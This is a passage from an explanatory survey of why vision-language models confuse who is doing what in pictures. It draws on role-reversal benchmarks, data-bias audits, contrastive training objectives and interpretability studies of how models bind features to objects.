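| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.0 | 64.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 32.8 | 60.3 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.0 | 48.3 | 53.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 37.5 | 49.8 | 45.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 47.5 | 45.8 | 49.0 |

Writing an analysis made only the two Qwen3-VL models clearly better than chance. The others ended up at about 50 per cent, so the analysis removed much of their preference for the ordinary sentence but didn't give them a reliable way to find the right one. It also took longer, with Qwen3-VL-8B needing 7.7 seconds per picture instead of 0.9.

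Models that always reason before answering scored between 54.5 and 68.3 per cent with the standard prompt, and the slowest, InternVL3.5-8B, took 107 seconds per picture. Kimi-VL reached 73.3 per cent with the structured prompt. Some of the gain may come from a hint, because that prompt also included an instruction to consider uncommon possibilities, and the uncommon answer is always correct on CAIT.

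The prompt probably also explains most of a discrepancy between two papers. *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives Qwen3-VL-8B a score of 70.5 per cent on CAIT, while the earlier *Seeing vs. Believing*, which shares three of its authors, gives the same model 38.0. The lower score is for an instant answer. The higher one is most likely for a reasoned answer, because it falls between the 64.3 and 75.0 that the model reached when it wrote an analysis first, and other experiments by Ling and colleagues have models reason step by step. But the prompt can't explain the whole discrepancy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63.8 per cent in the later paper, ten points above its best result in the table, so the wording of the question or the way the researchers extracted the answers may also have differed.

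Training can also weaken the preference for the ordinary sentence. *Seeing vs. Believing* fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-VL models on 240 of the CAIT pictures and tested them on the other 160. The fine-tuning left the vision encoder unchanged and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 42.5 to 57.5 per cent and the 3B model's from 40.0 to 58.1 per cent, which is not much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Ling and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B only on written questions whose correct answers go against common sense, and it then scored 87.5 per cent on CAIT.

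All of these gains are hard to interpret because CAIT has no ordinary scenes. A model that had learned always to choose the stranger sentence would score 100 per cent without looking at a single picture. Ling and colleagues report that their model kept its general abilities, which makes this habit less likely in its case. It is more of a concern for the 240-picture fine-tuning, where the stranger sentence was the right answer in every training example. Adding 400 ordinary scenes to the test, such as zookeepers feeding bear cubs, would settle whether the models rely on this habit.

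### Four ways to arrive at the wrong sentence

The wrong answers on CAIT have several causes. The researchers read the models' responses for a sample of 200 errors made under the structured prompt and sorted the errors into four types.

In the first type of error, the model detects the right evidence but answers according to what usually happens. Shown a boy leading a woman by the hand, InternVL3.5-8B described him as slightly ahead, then added that parents typically lead children and chose "a parent is guiding a little boy". *Seeing vs. Believing* calls this statistical frequency bias.

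In the second type, logical impossibility, the model rejects the pictured event outright as impossible. Gemma-3-12B chose "A cat swats a toy mouse" for a picture of a toy mouse swatting a cat, and its output explained that a toy mouse cannot swat anything. That would be a sensible argument about a real cat and a toy, but the question was about what the picture showed.

In a semantic binding failure, a model recognizes the figures in a picture but confuses their roles. Given a picture of a dragon stabbing a knight with a sword, Gemma-3-12B correctly identified the knight, the dragon and the swords. But it described the dragon's sword as pointing away from the knight, and concluded that the knight was the attacker.

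In the fourth type, alignment failure, the model's final answer doesn't match its reasoning. In one example, a girl was leading her father, who sat on a bicycle, by a rope tied to the handlebars. InternVL3.5-8B's reasoning reached the correct option, B, but its final answer was A.

Models without a built-in reasoning stage mostly made errors of the first and third types. Reasoning models made fewer of those, but more often declared the scene impossible or gave an answer that contradicted their own reasoning. These differences matter for repairing a model, because a better vision encoder might help with the dragon's sword but would not fix an answer that contradicts a correct analysis. The sorting relies on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how they reached their answers.

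### When neither role is more likely

CAIT can't show how well a model identifies roles when expectations don't interfere. ROLECUE, Abtahi and Maksud's test with a person in red and a person in blue, comes closer to measuring this, because someone in a red T-shirt is no more likely to be pushing than someone in a blue one. For each of the 12 actions, the agent is in red and in blue equally often, and on the left and on the right equally often. Each arrangement has four versions, which makes 12 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 192 pictures.

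The test has three parts. In the image-only part, the model must identify which person in the picture is performing the action. In the text-only part, it must do the same for a sentence. In the joint part, it is given both and must determine whether they agree. The sentences are in German, Turkish, Japanese, English, Korean and Bangla, and half of them mention the patient (the one acted on) first. The researchers asked each question twice, swapping answers A and B, so that a preference for one letter would cancel out.

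Seven of the eight main models identified the agent in more than 95 per cent of the pictures. With letter-only prompts, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 99.0 per cent here but only 38.0 per cent on CAIT. The tests differ in other ways, since colours are easy to name and CAIT's pictures are much more varied. Still, a gap of 61 points would be hard to explain if the model simply couldn't see who was acting.

InternVL3.5-8B had the lowest score of the eight models, 91.7 per cent, almost entirely because it reversed the roles in the chasing pictures. LLaVA-OneVision-7B and MiniCPM-V-4.5 each got 9 of the 16 chasing pictures right but made no errors on the other eleven actions. Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 13 right. Abtahi and Maksud excluded chasing from the joint results for these four models, based on the image-only answers and before looking at the joint ones.

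The joint part is where the large failures appear, and the separate tests help to locate them.

| Model and sentences | Picture alone (%) | Sentence alone (%) | Both together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B, Japanese, patient first | 99.4 | 100.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, Japanese, agent first | 99.0 | 100.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, German, patient first | 99.4 | 36.4 | 18.8 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5, German, patient first | 100.0 | 15.6 | 6.8 |

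MiniCPM scored 6.8 per cent mainly because it misread sentences. It named the right agent in every picture, but when a German sentence mentioned the patient first, it usually took the patient for the agent. It therefore accepted false sentences and rejected true ones. It made the same mistake with English passives, parsing only 11.4 per cent of the patient-first sentences correctly. Anyone who saw only the joint score might have concluded that the model couldn't tell who was pushing whom in the pictures.

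InternVL3.5-8B, by contrast, could answer both halves of the question but failed when it had to combine them. Abtahi and Maksud combined its answers outside the model, counting them as a "match" if the answer for the picture and the answer for the sentence named the same colour, and as a "mismatch" otherwise. This gave 99.4 per cent correct, 44.9 points more than the model's own joint answers and the largest such gap in the study.

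Much of that gap comes from a tendency to answer yes. InternVL3.5-8B accepted 99.4 per cent of the sentences that matched the picture, but also 90.3 per cent of those that didn't. A model that answers yes to nearly everything will be right about half the time if half the sentences are true. The researchers then raised the threshold for counting an answer as yes. They set the threshold on ten of the actions and tested it on the eleventh, repeating this for each action, and accuracy rose from 54.5 to 87.8 per cent. That removes about three quarters of the gap. The adjustment needs examples with known answers, so the 87.8 per cent isn't comparable to the scores of unadjusted models. Still, the improvement suggests the model had more information about the roles than its answers showed.

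Telling Qwen3-VL-8B to work in steps lowered its score on the Japanese agent-first sentences in this comparison from 62.5 to 54.2 per cent. The prompt asked it to identify the agent in the picture, then the agent in the sentence, and then compare them. This looks like the opposite of the CAIT result, where a structured prompt nearly doubled the same model's score. The likely reason for the difference is that the model could write out its steps on CAIT, but here it had to reply with a single letter and so had nowhere to work through them.

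Larger models had much less trouble. Qwen3-VL-32B parsed every patient-first sentence correctly in all six languages and answered nearly all the joint questions correctly. InternVL3.5-38B scored at least 90 per cent on patient-first sentences in every language. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also generally scored high, though their scores varied somewhat between languages. The German result for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL shows that size alone is not enough. Gemma-4-12B, a newer and smaller model, parsed 87.5 per cent of the same German sentences correctly and identified the agent in all 192 pictures.

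### Roles in video

Video should make some of this easier, because a clip shows who moved first and who is gaining on whom. Benschop, Dauwels and van Gemert (2026) tested this in *Assessing Situational and Spatial Awareness of VLMs with Synthetically Generated Video*, using four-second clips from a game engine in which two characters face each other on a street and one attacks the other. Each clip is paired with one in which the attacker is on the other side, and the model has to answer "Left" or "Right".

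Benschop and colleagues tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, which often gave the same side whichever character was attacking. When the researchers dressed the character on the left in red and the one on the right in blue, and mentioned the colours in the prompt, the models made fewer mistakes but were still unreliable. They conclude that many of the errors came from confusion over "left" and "right" rather than a failure to follow the movement. This is plausible, since the attacker's own left is not the viewer's left. If so, the uncoloured version overstates how often these models mistake the attacker.

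In a further test, models had to judge whether one of two people walking was following the other. The prompt defined following as walking in exactly the same direction, and in the "false" clips the directions differed by 30 degrees. Accuracy ranged from 48.8 to 57.3 per cent, and random guessing on 80 clips would reach the higher figure about one time in ten. The test measures recognition of direction more than of roles, because the model never has to say who is following whom. The scores also depend on a second program that converted the models' free-form replies into labels. Gemma3-4B's replies were often so short that this program had to guess.

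VELOCITI, a 2024 benchmark made from short film clips, includes false captions that attribute an action to someone else in the same clip. A model has to accept the true caption and reject the false one. Averaged over all the benchmark's tests, the best models of the time did both in roughly half of the cases, compared with more than nine out of ten for people. Those models are now old, and the tests on synthetic clips covered only small models, so neither result shows how often the strongest video models of 2026 make this mistake.

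### From generated pictures to photographs

CAIT and ROLECUE both use generated pictures. These can show scenes that are hard to find in photographs, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger. They can also show the same push 16 times with the colours and sides exchanged, which no photo archive contains. A newly generated picture is also unlikely to have been in a model's training data.

Image generators also make mistakes. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), Lin, Su and colleagues built a test from odd scenes, such as a giant cat towering over city buildings. The most common fault they found in the test material was pictures that didn't fully match their captions. They began with 18,000 generated pictures and captions and kept 4,698 questions after five people had checked them, though they also dropped some material for other reasons, such as questions that gave away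 their own answers. If a generator is asked for a bear cub feeding a zookeeper but draws the zookeeper feeding the cub, and nobody notices, a model that describes the picture correctly is marked wrong.

In CAIT, the five people disagreed with the official answer 5.2 per cent of the time, and some of that will have been carelessness. Bad pictures therefore can't explain why a model is wrong 62 per cent of the time, but they could explain a fair part of Grok 4.3's 10.7 per cent error rate. In ROLECUE, three recorded assessments agreed on the agent in each of the first 96 pictures. For the other 96, the two records are identical and carry the same reviewer's ID, so one person may have made both.

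*Seeing vs. Believing* also uses CLIP to check the CAIT pictures automatically, but the results show more about CLIP than about the pictures. CLIP's average similarity score was 0.295 for both the correct caption and the one with the roles reversed, with the reversed caption ahead by 0.0007. The researchers take these scores as a sign that the pictures and captions match. The scores do suggest that the pictures contain the right participants, but they can't confirm that the roles are right, because CLIP gives both captions almost the same score. On Winoground's photographs, CLIP did only slightly better, with 0.261 for the correct caption and 0.258 for the other.

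A correctly drawn picture can still differ from a photograph in ways that matter. CAIT's pictures scored as less distorted than Winoground's photographs on two automatic measures, so blur and noise are unlikely to have caused the errors. But some CAIT animals have human-like features, and some pictures are cartoons. ROLECUE shows only men, two at a time, in bright plain colours. In a real street, another person may be standing in front of the agent, or the two people involved may both be wearing grey.

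An error rate on reversed scenes also does not measure how often a model will be wrong in everyday use. Suppose a collection holds 10,000 photographs of an adult and a child walking hand in hand, and the child is leading in 50 of them. A model that was wrong on 62 per cent of the reversed scenes and 1 per cent of the rest would make about 130 errors, for an overall accuracy of 98.7 per cent. Those errors would include 31 of the 50 photographs in which the child was leading. Both error rates are assumed, because the 2026 tests contain no photographs from which to measure them.

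## How does training data produce these errors?

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its average error on the training examples, so rare kinds of example have little effect on the result. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 training photographs show people wearing hoods. One setting of the parameters gets 2 per cent of the photographs wrong, with or without hoods, for a total of 2,000 errors. Another gets wrong 1 per cent of the photographs without hoods and 40 per cent of those with hoods, for a total of 990 + 400 = 1,390 errors. Training favours the second setting, although it is far worse for people in hoods. The same can happen to people who crouch or stand in poor light if the training set contains few such pictures.

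The best way to show that data causes an error is to change the data, retrain the model and see whether the error changes. Many studies instead compare finished models. These usually differ in architecture and training length as well as in data, so the comparison shows only that certain data and certain errors occur together.

### Too few pictures of some people

*FairFace* (2019) compared gender classifiers trained on different collections of face photographs. When the training collection was racially balanced, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between men and women, and between White and non-White faces. Most of the other classifiers were biased towards the label "male" and were less accurate on women and non-White faces. The accuracy gap between men and women reached 32 percentage points for the classifier trained on the smallest collection. The collections also differed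 in size and picture quality, so racial balance may not account for all of the improvement.

A training set with equal numbers of faces from each racial group can still produce unequal accuracy. *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets* (2021) trained face-recognition models on different mixtures of four racial groups. With equal numbers from each group, accuracy ranged from 67.0 to 75.8 per cent across the groups. Training only on African faces narrowed the range to between 69.7 and 73.1 per cent and raised the average slightly, from 70.4 to 71.1 per cent.

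Neither experiment tested whether a system would call a person an animal. The number of pictures of each group seems to be a poor predictor of that error. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* counted people by group in a set of 400 million web images used to train open versions of CLIP. Automatic labelling classed the person as White in about 28 per cent of the boxes around people, about four times as many as for Black people, the next largest group. More than half the boxes gave no clear information about race. Latino, Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian people were rarer still. Yet in the CLIP audit described earlier, Black people received non-human labels far more often than people in those three smaller groups. OpenAI trained the audited CLIP on its own unpublished data, which may have had a different mix. If the mix was similar, the words that accompanied the pictures probably mattered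 more than the number of pictures.

### Backgrounds that give the animal away

If most training photographs of cows show pasture, a network can reduce its error by treating grass as evidence for "cow". *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes a commercial service that correctly labelled a cow in an alpine pasture. For cows on a beach, the service's top labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal.

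"Recognition in Terra Incognita" measured how well a network recognizes animals in new places, using 57,868 pictures from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. A camera trap stays in one place, so its pictures all have nearly the same background. The researchers trained a network on pictures from ten locations, then tested it on pictures taken there on other days and on pictures from nine new locations.

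| Accuracy (%) | Familiar locations | New locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, 2018 | 79.2 | 58.9 |
| Cropped to the animal, 2018 | 91.9 | 80.4 |
| Cropped to the animal, 2026 | 91.7 | 84.5 |

Cropping the pictures removes most of the background, and it more than halved the errors at both familiar and new locations. But even with cropped pictures, the 2018 network made 2.4 times as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones. New locations also differ in camera angle and lighting. The mix of species was similar, so it probably doesn't explain the gap.

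The 2026 figures come from *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026), which trained several newer models on the same collection. The best was WildCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to wildlife pictures. Accuracy at familiar locations hardly changed in eight years, but the gap between familiar and new locations shrank by about a third. The comparison is approximate because the two studies selected and cropped the pictures differently.

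Training on one region can also make a model worse elsewhere. Santamaria and colleagues added a small trainable component to CLIP and trained it on pictures from the Serengeti. The model scored 84.8 per cent on other Serengeti pictures but only 16.2 per cent on pictures from the nine American test locations. Most of the species differ between the two continents, so the background is only part of the reason for the gap. CLIP without the Serengeti training scored 34.7 per cent on the same American pictures, so the training more than halved its accuracy there.

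Researchers can isolate the effect of background by cutting out a bird and pasting it into different scenes. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP correctly classified 88.3 per cent of water birds over water but only 70.1 per cent over land. For land birds, the figures were 99.1 per cent over land and 90.5 per cent over water.

The background's effect is harder to judge in ordinary photographs. *Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models* (Schiappa, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) found that ten models mostly recognised everyday objects without the background. CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs, has an "easy" set and a "hard" set, the second of which researchers chose to test unusual backgrounds. CLIP gets 32.1 per cent of the easy pictures wrong and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones. *Are We Done with Object-Centric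 Learning?* (2025) argues that reliance on background can't be the only reason for such gaps.

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) looked for the causes of these errors by hiding one region of a picture at a time from CLIP and measuring how much the score for its chosen label fell. By this test, background accounted for only 6.23 per cent of the errors on the easy pictures and 7.26 per cent on the hard ones. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. But when they used an image editor to put objects from 33 categories in front of 20 kinds of background, CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.78 points on average. The drop was close to zero for a few categories and more than 50 points for others.

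The editing may have spoiled some of the pictures, but both results could also be right. Suppose a jaguar in a forest gets a similarity of 0.25 for "jaguar" and 0.24 for "cheetah", and the trees contribute 0.02 to the "jaguar" score. On a lawn, the "jaguar" score drops to 0.23 and the model picks "cheetah". Hiding regions one at a time would then show that the label "cheetah" depends on the cat's body, and the method would classify the error as a confusion between similar animals, even though the model would have labelled the same animal correctly in the forest.

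### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Some of the labels used to train and test models are wrong. In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets. For the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the figure was about 6 per cent. Software flagged suspicious labels and people checked them, so the estimates leave out any errors the software missed.

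Those rates are high compared with the rate of the errors an auditor is looking for. If a model mistakes one person in a thousand for an animal, wrong labels may easily outnumber its real mistakes. The auditor therefore has to look at every picture where the model's output differs from the label.

Wrong labels in a training set can also create a spurious correlation. Beery and colleagues describe a labeling problem in Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of more than three million camera-trap pictures. A single species label sometimes covers a group of up to ten pictures, although the animal appears in only a few of them. If a network were trained on the pictures one by one, its training data would include some views of empty savanna labeled "zebra", and it could learn to associate those views with zebras.

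Web captions are often ambiguous even when they are correct, because they describe a whole image and not each person or animal in it. "Rex with Charlie on the beach" doesn't identify which of the two is the dog. A model can learn what common words refer to because they appear with many different pictures, but it has fewer examples of rare ones.

LAION-400M excludes image-caption pairs with a CLIP similarity score below 0.3, a filter meant to remove captions that don't fit their images. This should catch a caption about a car under a picture of a dog, but it is unlikely to catch one that reverses who is doing what, since CLIP gave almost the same scores to the correct and reversed captions for the CAIT pictures.

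### When one participant usually has the role

Even a training set with perfect labels can teach a model to expect certain people in certain roles. Zhao, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this in *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), using photographs labelled with an action and the participant in each role. In the training pictures of cooking, the cook was a woman in 67 per cent and a man in the rest. The trained model amplified this skew, identifying the cook as a woman in 84 per cent of cooking pictures.

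A simple strategy would produce almost the same figures. Suppose a model can tell whether the cook is a man or a woman in half of 100 pictures, and labels the cook a woman in the other half because most cooks in training were women. In the clear half it labels 33.5 cooks as women and 16.5 as men on average, so the total is 83.5 women and 16.5 men. This strategy is sensible if the only aim is to minimize errors, but every error mislabels a man as a woman. If a picture of a male cook also contains a woman and the model identifies her as the cook, that is a role error.

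Zhao and colleagues adjusted the model's predictions so that, taken together, they stayed closer to the ratios in the training data. This reduced the amplification in role labelling by 40.5 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. They did not retrain the model on a balanced set, so the experiment doesn't show how much that would have helped.

Expectations can outweigh evidence even when the picture is fairly clear. Suppose men lead dogs 99 times as often in the training data as dogs lead men, and a new picture favours the reversed reading by 20 to 1. This means that such a picture would be 20 times as likely if the dog were leading. Bayes' rule multiplies the two ratios:

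odds that the dog is leading = (1/99) × 20 = 20/99

probability that the dog is leading = 20 / (20 + 99) ≈ 17 per cent

The model would report that the man is leading, with 83 per cent confidence. It would report the reverse only if the evidence in the picture favoured that reading by more than 99 to 1.

The calculation assumes that only two readings are possible, that the model has learned the training ratio accurately, and that it combines this ratio with the evidence according to Bayes' rule. A neural network doesn't store the ratio and the evidence as separate numbers, so 17 per cent illustrates the effect and doesn't predict any particular model's output. In models that write text, patterns learned from text alone also affect the output, as the next section explains.

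If reversed scenes are as rare in use as in training, 17 per cent is the correct probability, and a model that ignored the prior ratio would make more errors overall. The estimate is too low when reversed scenes are more common in use than in training. In a test where half the scenes are reversed, the same evidence would justify a probability of 20/21, or about 95 per cent. If a tenth of the training scenes were reversed, the prior ratio would be 9 to 1 and the model's estimate would rise to 69 per cent, even with the same evidence from the picture. Some of the gain from fine-tuning on 240 reversed CAIT pictures may have come from a similar change in the prior ratio.

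### Does more data cure the problem?

Ten times as many pictures from the same sources would still show men leading dogs 99 times as often as dogs leading men. More data can therefore help only if the model gets better at recognizing what is in the picture, so that clear evidence of a dog leading a man outweighs the 99-to-1 imbalance.

A larger collection may also contain worse material. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* compared two CLIP models with the same 428-million-parameter architecture, ViT-L/14, one trained on the 400 million image-text pairs in LAION-400M and the other on the 2.3 billion in LAION-2B-en. The researchers gave both models the eight-label test on 597 studio portraits described earlier.

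| Result (%) | 400 million pairs | 2.3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 73.9 | 75.4 |
| Portraits labelled "human being" | 18.6 | 9.4 |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2 | 41.3 |
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0 | 77.4 |

ImageNet accuracy rose by 1.5 points while the share of portraits labelled "human being" halved. Anyone choosing between the two models by ImageNet score would have picked the one that did worse on the portraits. The researchers also ran hate-speech detection software on samples of the captions, and the share it flagged rose from 0.298 to 0.344 per cent.

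The portraits that lost the label "human being" mostly became "criminal" or "suspicious person", so the audit isn't evidence that more data makes a model call people animals. Its result also depends on the list of labels (see the section on people and animals). The datasets differed in more than size. For the larger one, the compilers set the minimum CLIP similarity at 0.28 instead of 0.3, which let in pairs that matched less well. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025) reports that LAION-5B, the source of LAION-2B-en, also kept images tagged as potentially harmful, an estimated 3 per cent of the total.

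*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the audit to 14 models and found that the result held for only one of three architectures. In that architecture, ViT-L/14, more data again lowered the score for "human being" and raised "criminal" predictions by 37.5 per cent on average. In the two smaller architectures, more data raised the score for "human being" and cut "criminal" predictions by a third. Animal labels scored close to zero in every model, and misclassification as an animal decreased as the data grew. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that choosing different labels could reverse the findings, and that differences in batch size and number of training epochs probably affected them.

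*Leveraging Diffusion Perturbations for Measuring Fairness in Computer Vision* (2023) reached the opposite result on a different task. Models had to name the occupation of people in generated pictures, and the researchers edited each picture to vary the person's apparent race. On a fairness score where higher is better, CLIP got 0.861 when trained on LAION's set of 2 billion image-text pairs and 0.835 when trained on its set of 400 million. The model trained on the smaller LAION set also scored lowest with ViT-L/14, the architecture from the original audit. But OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs from another collection, scored 0.884, so the choice of pictures mattered as well as their number.

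Models trained on more data may also reproduce human prejudice more closely. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) found that dataset size predicts how closely the biases in CLIP models' impressions of faces resemble human biases.

The largest comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), tested 194 public models on composite pictures of a car with a background and a second object, either of which may be misleading. For example, a pickup truck might be on a city street next to a traffic light. Each model's score was its accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match and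 0 no relation. The correlation between score and model size was only 0.05.

How the data was selected also mattered. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated set of about two billion pairs, averaged 78.7 per cent on the worst combination, while those trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion pairs averaged 54.1 per cent. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to curation, but the models may also differ in architecture. Their stronger evidence comes from seven groups of models matched for architecture family, image resolution and patch size. Models trained on larger and curated datasets tended to do better there too, but the researchers didn't train the models, so they couldn't control for other differences.

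*DataComp* also suggests that selection helps, since its models gave almost no faces an animal label. But its compilers removed explicit images and blurred every face they detected, so the low rate could have more than one cause. A small dataset can also be enough for some purposes. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* reports that CLIPpy, a modified model trained on 12 million image-text pairs, depended less on the background than CLIP, which was trained on 400 million.

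Adding training examples of the specific situation a model gets wrong can produce much larger gains. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of spurious correlation from mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-4o had made on questions about real pictures, and added ten synthetic questions for each. The best of 15 models scored 37.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4 per cent, and the researchers conclude that the improvement extends to correlations not in the training examples. But every question in the test contains a misleading cue, so some of the gain may come from learning to avoid the obvious answer, as with CAIT.

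## How do architecture and training objective produce these errors?

A VLM that writes answers passes a picture of a dog leading a man through a vision encoder, a merger and a language model. Each component can lose the information about who is leading. Even when that information reaches the last layers of the language model, the answer may describe the more usual scene, a man leading a dog.

### Contrastive training and word order

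Many VLMs take their vision encoder from a contrastive model such as CLIP, which has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its whole input into a single vector. The similarity sⱼₖ between image j and caption k is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Each training step uses a batch of N images with their N captions and computes all N × N similarities. One softmax gives the probability that image i belongs with each of the captions, and another gives the probability that caption i belongs with each of the images. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the correct pairs:

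L = −(1/2N) × Σᵢ [ log( exp(100sᵢᵢ) / Σₖ exp(100sᵢₖ) ) + log( exp(100sᵢᵢ) / Σₖ exp(100sₖᵢ) ) ]

Training adjusts both encoders to make L smaller. The factor of 100 is a typical setting.

Suppose a text encoder ignores word order, so it produces the same vector for "a man pulling a dog" and "a dog pulling a man". A training batch contains pictures of a man pulling a dog, a bowl of fruit and a red bus. If the first picture has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.15 to the other two, the probability of the correct caption is above 0.999999. The loss for that picture is then almost zero, so learning word order could barely reduce it further.

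If the batch also includes "a dog pulling a man" as a fourth caption, and it too scores 0.30, the probability of the correct caption drops to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69. Training can reduce this loss only by separating the two captions' scores. If the correct caption reaches 0.32 while the reversed one stays at 0.30, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13.

The loss depends only on what is in the batch. A text encoder that ignores word order can do as well as one that uses it if the words alone are enough to tell the batch's captions apart. Likewise, an image encoder can do as well without representing who is doing what to whom if no other picture in the batch shows the roles reversed. Reversed scenes are rare on the web, so a batch will seldom contain both versions.

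In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how much word order matters for matching pictures with captions. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard photo collections, and most models lost little accuracy. Cutting each picture into nine pieces and rearranging them also had little effect. They also cite an earlier experiment in which training contrastive models on unordered lists of words instead of captions did not noticeably harm image classification. That experiment is more direct evidence about training, because the models learned without word order.

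This does not prove that CLIP's image encoder discards roles. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that CLIP treats its input as an unordered collection of concepts when it compares images with text, but not within images or text alone. If so, the image vector may contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, even though the comparison with a caption does not use it. A VLM that keeps the image encoder but uses a language model in place of that comparison could still recover this information.

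### Adding swapped captions

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO, a test of attribution, relations and word order with more than 50,000 items. For the relations part, they cropped photographs to two objects and paired each true caption with its reversal, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". Random guessing would score 50 per cent. CLIP scored 63 per cent and FLAVA 25 per cent. BLIP gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81 per cent.

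To address this, the researchers added the missing captions to the batch. A program swapped two nouns, verb phrases or other parts of each caption, so the model compared every image with 2N captions instead of N. The researchers also added pictures that CLIP rated as very similar to those already in the batch. NegCLIP, the small CLIP model they fine-tuned this way, scored 81 per cent on relations, and its accuracy on attributes rose from 62 to 71 per cent. Its performance on ordinary classification and retrieval hardly changed.

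Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *SugarCrepe* that many tests of this kind can be solved without the picture. For example, a program can reject a caption that says grass is eating a horse because the sentence is implausible. They tried two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar, on ten existing tasks. On nine of them, a text-only model beat all 17 CLIP models tested.

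For their own test, the researchers had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible false captions, and removed any that fit the picture. They then balanced the set by matching each item whose true caption was more plausible with one whose false caption was more plausible by about the same margin, and did the same for grammar. Both text-only models scored about 50 per cent on this balanced set. The researchers also used the older methods to generate false captions for the same photographs, for comparison.

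| Accuracy on swapped captions (%) | Older method | SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, as released | 71.6 | 63.3 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ordinary captions | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| NegCLIP | 94.4 | 75.3 |
| People | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The second row is the proper baseline because NegCLIP was also fine-tuned on these photographs. Over that baseline, the swapped captions added about 26 points on the older test but only 4.5 on SugarCrepe. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from learning what a false caption looks like. Some of the remaining 4.5 points could have the same source, since SugarCrepe was balanced only for plausibility and grammar.

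The design of NegCLIP makes this shortcut easy to learn. Its swapped training captions never match any picture, so the model can reduce its loss by giving odd sentences a low score whatever the image shows. A model that did this would give the correct caption a low score when a dog is leading a man, because that caption is odd. A safer training set would include pictures of the reversed scenes, so that each sentence is right for one picture and wrong for another.

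The best of the 17 CLIP models, all from 2023 or earlier, scored 67 per cent on SugarCrepe's object swaps, which come closest to exchanging roles. People scored 99 per cent. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better, but the largest, with 2.5 billion parameters, scored only 62 per cent.

### How a VLM connects features to objects

A VLM that writes answers gives its language model many visual tokens instead of compressing the picture into one vector. The language model must then combine the tokens that belong together. To describe a red square and a blue circle, it has to connect "red" with "square" rather than "circle".

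Tokens in the language model exchange information through attention. In each layer, the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more it takes in of that other token's value, which carries the information passed between them. Each layer has several attention heads, which run this process in parallel.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced this process in Qwen2-VL-7B. They showed the model a grid of coloured shapes with a caption that described all but one, and the model had to complete the caption by describing the remaining shape. In the middle layers, peaking around layer 19, the vector at the end of the caption mainly represented where that shape was. Its colour and shape appeared a few layers later. They call the model's internal markers of location "position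 IDs". The position ID for the top left corner is the same whether a red square or a blue circle is there.

The researchers altered these markers to test whether the model relies on them. They first calculated the average difference between the keys at two grid positions over many images. Colours and shapes varied between the images, so this average mostly reflected position. They then showed the model four shapes and had it complete a sentence about the colour of one, for example the square. They added the average difference to the square's keys and subtracted it from those of another shape, such as the circle. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model named the circle's colour 93 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of positions. The same change in earlier layers had far less effect.

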